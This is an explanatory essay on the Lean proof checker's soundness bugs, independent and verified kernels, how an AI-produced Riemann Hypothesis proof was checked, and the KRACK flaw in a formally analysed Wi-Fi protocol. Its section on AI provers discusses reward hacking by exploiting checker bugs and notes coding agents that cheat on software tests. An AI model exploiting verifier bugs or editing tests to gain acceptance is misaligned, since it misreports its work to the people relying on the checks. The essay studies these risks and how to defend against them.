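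On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both the kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that no consistent logic can prove. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it in Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

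The error concerned *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A type is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. For such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a special kind of list for trees. The kernel checked the auxiliary type, but a parameter that the auxiliary type didn't use was left out and never checked. An ill-formed expression in that position was enough to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

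An ordinary proof could not trigger this bug, because the part of Lean that reads what an author types does check that position. Only a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel could trigger it. Some people proposed restricting such programs, but de Moura calls this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's stored files directly or modify memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

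The usual precautions did not help against this bug. Lean's developers acknowledge in the 2026 release notes for version 4.32.2 that it worked even against Comparator, which also means that the list of axioms gave no warning. A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a much milder kernel bug. It required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and according to the release notes for version 4.32.1, it did not affect Comparator.

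The two checkers accepted the Collatz disproof for different reasons. nanoda examined the position that the official kernel skipped, but it didn't verify the name of the type in expressions that extract one component of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this error, and nanoda's current version already had a fix, but the older version accepted the ill-formed expression in the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

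### How independent are independent checkers?

Lean stores each proof as a complete object that other programs can recheck. Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing the proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, only for it to break down with the first one. He also objected to how much Lean's kernel contains. In set theory, inductive types and recursion are derived from a few principles, and a mistake in such a derivation cannot cause a contradiction because the kernel still checks the result. Lean's kernel has the rules for inductive types built in, so a programming mistake in those rules can make it accept anything.

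Within weeks, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with the company's internal models and found further errors, which bear on the first objection. The table combines de Moura's account with Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, released on 21 August.

| Error in the official kernel | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Part of a nested type escaped checking (the Collatz bug) | Yes, an older version, because of its own bug |
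| The test for whether something is a proposition could give the wrong answer | Yes |
| Stored results made a comparison depend on which comparisons came before it | No |
| A memory counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | No |
| Several programming mistakes that Selsam found in late July | No |

So nanoda catches errors that the official kernel misses, although most of these exploits came from people testing the software, and nobody had believed the false theorems. But one false proof used the error in the test for propositions to get past both programs, without needing a second, unrelated bug. Independent checkers implement the same logic, and their developers can make the same mistake or copy it. Mario Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Lean's developers believe that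 lean4lean did not have the error in the test for propositions, so using it as a third checker would probably have stopped that proof.

### Whether AI provers look for bugs

Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena treats it as too simple to conclude that a Lean check of an AI proof now means little because Lean may have more bugs and AI systems will exploit them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues do expect provers trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model gets a reward for each accepted proof, to exploit any loophole that increases the reward. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops it, wrote in December (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

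Both can be right, because a model can learn to use a bug without looking for one. A prover makes a huge number of attempts during training, and the training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including any attempt that happens to trigger a bug. The DeepSeek proofs could have arisen this way, though three are too few to tell. Breitner describes agents that would search Lean for an error because that is easier than proving the theorem. Some coding agents do cheat on software tests, but that often takes only an edit to a file, whereas getting past an up-to-date kernel requires finding a new bug in it.

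His observation is weaker evidence than it seems, since a successful exploit looks like a proof until another checker rejects it. Searching for exploits also takes less effort as models get better at finding bugs. Whichever view is right, it is sensible to run several checkers on every important AI proof.

### A checker with its own proof

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to use many checkers. Lean's developers (2026) promote independent implementations because if two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. They run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit a kernel. By December the Arena had 36 checkers, and its tests included the Collatz exploit. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others.

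Each additional checker makes a shared error less likely but can't rule one out. Breitner therefore wanted a verified checker, a program with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Carneiro had been working toward this for years with lean4lean. The paper *Lean4Lean* reported that the program could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. But his consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks finishing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

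On 30 July Breitner started on a different design, a checker that would justify every step within set theory. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. The work led to a tool that rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the expected rules. This is close to the approach Paulson recommends. The tool rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built on the stored-results error.

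Under Breitner's close supervision, Anthropic's Claude models then wrote a checker called con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) explains that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, that collection has a *model* in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each expression of that type as a member of the set. The type `False` becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz disproof. con-leche also executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

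### What the consistency proof assumes

The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. This theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when this set theory is. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that the two also prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. For Fermat's Last Theorem, trusting Lean's logic therefore means trusting this set theory and nothing stronger.

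Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. This risk is much smaller than that of relying on the official kernel for every proof, where a bug could affect any of them, including proofs built to exploit it. For con-leche's users, a bug in the official kernel matters only if it affected this one proof, which anyone can recheck with other kernels.

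The consistency theorem also describes con-leche as defined in Lean, but people run compiled code. The false Fermat proof depended on this kind of discrepancy. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A compiler error would now have to affect both programs in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

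The theorem that con-leche is consistent is itself a formal statement, so someone has to check that it is faithful. Lean's developers are working on simpler kernels partly to make such specifications easier to validate. They also want to verify parts of the compiler. Each new proof removes one thing people had to take on trust, but they must then trust that proof's own checker, logic and formal statement.

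The strictest checks are the hardest to apply to the largest proofs. External kernels work on an exported copy of a project, and de Moura writes that this approach does not scale to the size of projects now appearing. The code for the Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, has over 50 million lines, roughly four times as many as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some proposed libraries would exceed a billion lines. De Moura's team is working on a compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Lean users rushed to check it and chose con-leche, giving it an early test.

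## The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which begins as a sum with one term for each positive whole number:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2 the sum is π²/6, about 1.645. For s = 1 or less it grows without limit. Leonhard Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. As Dunn explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the factors produces each term of the sum once. This is why ζ carries information about the primes.

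In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended ζ to complex numbers a + bi, where a is the *real part*. The sum converges to a value only where the real part of s is above 1, but exactly one differentiable function on all complex numbers except 1 agrees with it there. That function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are its *trivial zeros*. It has infinitely many other zeros, the first at about 1/2 + 14.13i. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that these other zeros all have real part exactly 1/2.

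The zeros determine how much the number of primes below x differs from the usual estimate, the logarithmic integral. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. Each zero adds a wave to this difference, and the wave from a zero with real part a grows like xᵃ. If every a is 1/2, the difference grows only slightly faster than √x. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like x^0.6, which is 100 times √x when x is 10²⁰.

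### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. People announce such proofs every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge released a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib, but published no paper. For comparison, the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has about 230,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

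In his note, he gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that this number was a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic reports that an earlier request for Claude to resolve the hypothesis failed but led to a weaker result, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined by hand. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work for the full proof, whereas most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

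A day after the release, Lean users certified the proof in a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, the organizations behind Lean and its library, endorsed it. The statement follows four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog Xena eight days before the release, for use on any Lean project and especially on AI-generated ones:

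1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

### Mathlib's statement, clause by clause

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. It looks right, but it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, so the wording of the Riemann Hypothesis deserves a careful reading too. Mathlib's definition existed before the proof. It is a claim about every complex number s, with three conditions and a conclusion:

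| Part | In Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | `riemannZeta s = 0` | ζ is zero at s |
| Second condition | `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is none of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on |
| Third condition | `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 |
| Conclusion | `s.re = 1 / 2` | the real part of s is one half | Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about the release, removes the last two conditions in turn and proves in Lean what happens. Its Lean proofs use only Mathlib, and its conclusions are also easy to confirm by hand.

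Without the condition on −2 · (n + 1), the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The formula has n + 1 because n can be 0. Since s is complex and its real part is a real number, Lean treats −2 · (n + 1) as a complex number and 1 / 2 as one half, so its conventions for natural numbers do not affect the statement.

The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where ζ(s) has no value. Near 1, ζ(s) behaves like 1/(s − 1), but Lean's version must still have a value at 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that gave Mathlib its zeta function. The construction subtracts 1/(1 − s), which in Lean is 0 at s = 1, so the value there is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant.

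Loeffler's first announced version of the hypothesis lacked the condition s ≠ 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Lean's value for the zeta function at 1 had been 0, then s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Because the value is not 0, the condition is redundant, and Lean can prove that the two versions are equivalent. Keeping the condition still makes sense because readers can then understand the statement without knowing what value Lean assigns at a point where mathematicians leave the function undefined.

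Without the condition `riemannZeta s = 0`, the statement would be that nearly every complex number has real part 1/2, which is false for s = 3.

Other changes do more damage because the altered statement is still a true theorem. If s ranged over the real numbers and the conclusion were s = 1/2, no number would meet all the conditions, because ζ has no real zeros apart from the trivial ones, and the statement would be vacuous. A definition of `riemannZeta` with no nontrivial zeros would have the same effect. Mathlib rules that out with two theorems that serve as test lemmas. They show that its function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is above 1 and is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only the true zeta function has both properties.

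A valid proof is good evidence against one kind of mistake in the statement, a missing condition that makes it false, because a false statement can't be proved. Buzzard applies this reasoning to the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups, and he considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

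That evidence counts against only one kind of error. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. If a definition were so loose that it also fitted groups that don't belong, the list would be too long and the theorem easier to prove, so someone still has to read the definitions to catch that kind of error. This can take a lot of work. For example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The definitions for the Riemann Hypothesis were already in Mathlib, where experts had examined them.

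### The statements about Dirichlet L-functions

The release contains five theorems. Two express the Riemann Hypothesis, once in Mathlib's wording and once in an equivalent wording of the release's own. The other three extend it to *Dirichlet L-functions*. A *character* χ modulo N assigns each whole number n a complex number that depends only on the remainder of n on division by N. It satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n), and it is 0 exactly when n shares a factor with N. Its L-function is

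L(s, χ) = χ(1) + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …

When N = 1, the only character has the constant value 1, and its L-function is ζ. Number theorists use these functions to study primes with a given remainder, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19, which leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The *generalized Riemann hypothesis* for these functions is that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Mathlib had the functions but no statement of the hypothesis in this form, so the release added the definition `DirichletLZerosOnLine`. It covers every nonzero modulus N, every character χ modulo N and every complex number s. Its conditions are `0 < s.re`, `s.re < 1` and that the L-function of χ is zero at s. Its conclusion is that s has real part 1/2, as in Mathlib's statement about ζ.

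Mathlib's statement excludes the trivial zeros by listing them. The release's definition instead restricts s to a strip, which is simpler because the trivial zeros vary by character. The inequality 0 < Re(s) must be strict because some zeros lie on the line Re(s) = 0, as Artificial Wasteland reports and two small examples confirm.

The character modulo 2 that is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones has the L-function (1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s), which is zero wherever 2ˢ = 1. These points are s = 0 and points spaced about 9.06 apart above and below it on the imaginary axis. If the condition were `0 ≤ s.re` instead of `0 < s.re`, each of them would be a counterexample.

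The second example is the character modulo 5 that takes the values 1, −1, −1, 1 on the numbers 1 to 4. Its L-function at 0 equals −(1 − 2 − 3 + 4)/5 = 0. This character is *primitive*, meaning that it does not come from a smaller modulus. The release has a separate theorem for primitive characters. That restriction removes the column of zeros in the first example but not this zero at s = 0, so that theorem also needs the strict inequality.

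The upper limit, `s.re < 1`, excludes no genuine zeros, because L-functions have none with real part 1 or more. It does exclude the point s = 1, where some L-functions, such as ζ, are undefined.

The remaining theorem is that L(s, χ) is never zero when the real part of s is above 1/2, provided that `χ ≠ 1 ∨ s ≠ 1`. The sign ∨ means "or", so the condition excludes only the point where L has no value, which is s = 1 for characters that are 1 on every number sharing no factor with N. With "and" instead, the theorem would still be true and look almost the same, but it would leave out those characters altogether and so would no longer cover ζ.

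The joint certification names only the Riemann Hypothesis, so for the Dirichlet statements a reader depends on people who have read the lines that state them in the release. One is Rubinstein (2026), whose *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* links to an explanation of why those lines express the generalized hypothesis. The lines are few and everything they mention comes from Mathlib, so they are manageable to read. They cover only Dirichlet L-functions, although mathematicians also use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families.

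### Compiling 17 million lines

A library this size is hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change on the computer, because a Lean file can run arbitrary commands while it compiles.

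Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and published his results as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). By the next day, dozens of people had reported compiling the library and had reproduced the same file of exported proofs. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company behind the proof. This is a small worry because dozens of separate builds agreed, and Sutherland published his logs so that anyone can repeat the work.

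A Lean file compiles even if its proofs contain `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, so Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five theorems and found only the three standard ones. The library was built for Lean 4.33.1, which had the bug behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but using that bug would have added a fourth axiom to the list.

### How Comparator matches a proof to a statement

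A short file shows why another check is necessary:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

If the file doesn't import Mathlib's definition, Lean compiles the file without errors. The theorem has the right name and appears to have the right statement, its list of axioms is empty, and every correct kernel accepts it. In a library of 17 million lines, a similar substitution could be far from the main theorem, in a definition few people would look at.

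Comparator detects such substitutions. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes this procedure:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a *challenge* file. For the Riemann Hypothesis it imports only Mathlib and contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The submitted *solution* contains a theorem with the same name and a real proof.
2. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, so that code hidden in the solution cannot alter the challenge or the checking tools.
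3. It exports both results as plain data, a list of every definition, theorem and proof with all steps explicit. None of the submitted code runs after this point.
4. It collects every definition that the challenge's statement uses, then every definition that those use, and so on to the bottom. Each must be identical to the definition of the same name in the solution.
5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
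6. It sends the exported solution to Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, to others.

Step 4 rejects the two-line file above because the challenge defines `RiemannHypothesis` as the claim about every complex number s, and the solution defines it as `True`.

The procedure assumes that the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, and that the user has not already compiled the solution on the same system, since its code could have changed the challenge. To check that the library had not been altered, Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. His exported challenge was also identical to one that another project had published. The challenge and the definitions and facts it depends on total 51,692 entries, although the five statements take up only about twenty lines.

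Comparator was still running when Sutherland last updated his results on 20 November, because Lean's kernel processes the export, which is 61.6 gigabytes unpacked, on a single thread. It had already compared the statements and checked the axioms. An independent implementation of the comparison in con-leche had confirmed all five theorems. The joint statement a day later reported that both tools had matched the proof to Mathlib's statement.

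Comparator cannot check whether the challenge states the intended theorem. If the trusted file had let s range over the real numbers, Comparator would have approved a proof of that vacuous statement. Comparator also accepts uninformative answers to open questions. If a solver must fill a blank with `True` or `False` and prove the Riemann Hypothesis equivalent to the answer, Comparator accepts `RiemannHypothesis` itself. Lean therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, for every such solution.

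### The checkers' verdicts

Whether the proof exploits a bug depends on the programs that check it. Sutherland ran several within hours of the release.

| Checker | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest development version | accepted the export after just over three minutes on 64 threads |
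| lean4lean | accepted all files, but five only after Sutherland raised its limit on computing steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | declined to judge, since neither supported one type that the proof uses |

Declining a proof is different from rejecting it. A checker should stop when it reaches a construction it does not support, because guessing can produce unsound verdicts. However, the verified checkers people had already installed could not process the most prominent proof of the year, so users had to build a newer version from source. By the next day, con-ron had also accepted the proof. As the previous section explained, both verified checkers have been proved unable to accept a contradiction, which is the strongest available protection against a proof that exploits a bug.

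On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a compact edition that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator's strictest mode, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours. He ran it without the sandbox because his computers did not allow it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox.

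The two releases contain the same file of statements but use different versions of Mathlib, so the names in that file could mean different things. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agreed but some lower ones did not, and wrote that "we have not checked formally that the two versions are equivalent". The lower definitions probably differ only in form, since Mathlib's maintainers often reorganize them. Artificial Wasteland also compiled its 32 theorems about the clauses against both versions. For ζ the question hardly matters, because the original proof already establishes the hypothesis.

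### Certified but not understood

A reader of the joint statement knows that the Riemann Hypothesis is true but not why. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is an appeal to authority. He believes such results but does not claim to know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He was writing about OpenAI's results, a week before Alpöge's release.

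By that standard mathematicians know rather little, since few have read the proofs of most theorems they cite. Lean differs from an ordinary authority because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But Friedman is right that repeating the check does not give anyone a reason why the theorem is true that they could explain to a colleague.

Some uses of the theorem don't require understanding its proof. Many other theorems assume the Riemann Hypothesis or its generalization. For instance, a fast primality test that Gary Miller published in 1976 always gives the right answer if the generalized hypothesis is true for Dirichlet L-functions. People can use that consequence without understanding the 17 million lines, but they need to understand the ideas in the proof to extend its method to other L-functions.

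Part of the argument is already clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) divides it into three steps:

- An arithmetic estimate gives an upper bound, close to √x, on weighted sums over primes, after subtracting their expected size. The bound holds on stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y.
- If some zero had a real part above 1/2, its wave would eventually outgrow the bound. An upper bound is enough, because a wave that falls far below zero also rises far above it. So no zero lies to the right of 1/2.
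- A symmetry of ζ pairs each zero in the strip with another on the opposite side of the line. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left either.

Naskręcki's project checked the last two steps separately in Lean, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. These steps use classical methods that number theorists can follow. The estimate is the difficult part. It relies on chains of about √x *theta lifts*, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and on several other parts of modern number theory. Quanta Magazine quoted the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

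Attempts to write out the proof for human readers stop at the same estimate. Rubinstein posted 164 pages the day after the release and 265 pages the day after that, with help from Claude and other AI systems. He derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, which he reduces to 13 further hypotheses, none of which his draft proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that builds on the Lean proofs and Rubinstein's draft, but she states that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Because the Lean proof is complete, these gaps are in the explanation and give no reason to doubt the theorem.

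Alpöge's release has no written proof, so it avoids one problem of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a possible mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code. The problem will return as people write explanations. The kernel's check does not cover Rubinstein's 13 hypotheses as he words them, and each needs its own proof or a comparison with the Lean code. Interest in the explanations is high. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre when the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

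### A 940-page proof written by a person

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, Vakil had planned to publish it a year later, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found using different AI models.

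These reports do not show that Masullo's approach fails, because authors often repair gaps in long proofs and AI readers also raise false alarms. The draft and the Lean library have opposite weaknesses. A critic can point to a particular page of the draft, and Masullo can answer in the same language, but the proof's correctness depends on every page, and reading cannot give as much assurance as a kernel check. The kernel has checked every step in the Lean library, but a mathematician who opens one of its files is unlikely to find out what a given step is for.

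The speed of the response is also new. Human experts can take months or years to referee a proof of this length. If AI models can find real problems in hours, written proofs will get criticism sooner, even when nobody formalizes them.

### OpenAI's October results and the four questions

Buzzard wrote his four questions for a different collection, the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. More than half have no Lean code, so the questions do not apply to them. Readers have to judge those papers in the usual way, and OpenAI has retracted three of them because of a sign error.

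Of the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in its own right. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard suspects that it published some formalizations before they were finished. A reader of his post, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture in topology, has the same limitation.

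Comparator would not detect this problem, because the challenge file for the paper on Lech's conjecture contains the corollary, and a correct proof of the corollary would pass. Someone has to compare the challenge with the main theorem in the paper.

That leaves about 250 results whose code may well prove the main theorem. In *On mass-produced math* (10 October 2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote that people had still not answered all four questions for many of the papers. He had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail and knew of nothing preventing people from running them.

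Nobody appears to have announced a systematic check of these results since then. The joint statement of 21 November covers only the Riemann proof, which dozens of people compiled within a day. Checking the October collection would take similar work for each of about 250 theorems, most of which interest only a few specialists, and someone who knows the subject would have to read each statement.

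## Verified software that failed outside its specification

Formalization gaps are older than AI-written proofs. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved security properties of the protocol that most Wi-Fi networks came to use. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how to read traffic on those networks, but they found no error in the proof.

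### What the 2005 proof covered

The protocol, WPA2, is part of the 802.11 standard published by the engineering organization IEEE. A device and an access point, such as a laptop and a home router, start with a shared secret that typically comes from the Wi-Fi password. They use it to agree on a new session key in an exchange called the *four-way handshake*:

1. The access point sends the device a random number.
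2. The device picks its own random number, computes the session key from the shared secret and both numbers, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same session key and sends the device another key, for broadcasts to the whole network.
4. The device *installs* both keys, meaning that it starts encrypting with them, and sends a confirmation.

Changhua He and colleagues used a logic for network protocols developed at Stanford to prove secrecy, meaning that nobody else learns the session key, and authentication, meaning that each side has really been communicating with the other. According to the project's web page, Stanford Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, they also found serious vulnerabilities in the Wi-Fi standard, and IEEE adopted the fixes they suggested.

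The 2005 proof was written by hand, unlike the Lean proofs in the earlier cases. Mitchell (2009), one of its authors, listed full formal proofs as something the project did not aim for in that decade. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, call the 2005 arguments proof sketches. But the attack did not exploit a mistake in the reasoning, so a proof assistant would not have prevented it.

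### Installing the same key twice

For each packet, the device combines the session key with a counter to produce a stream of bits, then XORs the stream with the message. The counter starts at 0 when the device installs the key and goes up with every packet, so each packet gets a different stream. If two packets share a stream, anyone who knows the content of one can read the other. For example, if the stream is 0110 and the first message is 1011, the encrypted message is 1101. An attacker who knows the first message can XOR it with 1101 to recover the stream, then use the stream to decrypt the second packet.

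To cope with lost messages, the standard has the access point repeat the message from step 3 if it receives no confirmation. A device that receives this message again reinstalls the same key and resets its counter to 0. An attacker within radio range can cause this by relaying messages between the device and the access point and holding back the confirmation. The device then encrypts new packets with streams it has already used. Vanhoef and Piessens called this a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. Radio noise can also cause a reinstallation by accident if it destroys the confirmation.

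The attack let people read packets and, with two of the three encryption schemes that WPA2 permits, forge them. The problem was worse on some Linux and Android devices, which erased the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested, and then installed an all-zero key when they received the repeated message.

In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how the attack was possible despite a formal proof. Both proved properties still held. The attacker never learns the session key the two sides agreed on and cannot impersonate either of them in the handshake. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, but Vanhoef pointed out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that nobody had proved the handshake and the encryption secure together.

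Cremers and colleagues list three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which was enough to hide the attack. The model left out the encryption of data packets, so repeating a counter value had no consequences. It included only the counter for the broadcast key. Each participant went through its steps once in a fixed order, so no message could arrive twice. The theorem lacked a requirement that a device install each key only once, but adding it would not have exposed the flaw. The requirement would have been easy to prove, because nothing in the model could cause a second installation.

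The proof also includes an intermediate claim that the counter for the broadcast key only increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard. According to the abstract, the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", which a reader could easily have taken to include repeating a lost message.

The proof contributed to the general confidence in WPA2. In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalls being asked at his doctoral defence in July 2016 whether he was sure WPA2 was secure. He thought it was, because it had a proof and nobody had broken it in 14 years. Less than a year later, he found the flaw while finishing a different paper. He was rereading code from the OpenBSD operating system when he noticed the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

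### A model that can find the attack

Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, and IEEE adopted a slightly different one. Their 2018 paper *Release the Kraken* showed ways around it. One used a power-saving mode in which a device skips updates of the broadcast key and receives the current key again when it wakes. IEEE then added further countermeasures to its draft standard, again without a proof that they were sufficient.

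Cremers and colleagues built the first model detailed enough to contain KRACK. They used Tamarin, a program that takes a description of a protocol and a security property and looks for a proof or an attack. The model consists of seven interacting state machines and includes repeated messages, the power-saving mode and queues of unsent messages. Any number of devices can run any number of sessions. The attacker controls the whole network and immediately learns the key if two different messages are encrypted with the same key and counter value.

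That last assumption exaggerates the damage, but a proof against a stronger attacker also covers a weaker one. The assumption also makes KRACK a violation of secrecy, so the theorems could stay close to those of 2005 and the main change was to the model.

The KRACK attacks are possible in Cremers and colleagues' Tamarin model when it includes no countermeasures. After adding two countermeasures, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The countermeasures require a device not to reset the counter of a key it is already using, and to delete the broadcast key before entering power-saving mode. The analysis has about 70 lemmas, and Tamarin proves almost all of them automatically in about two hours.

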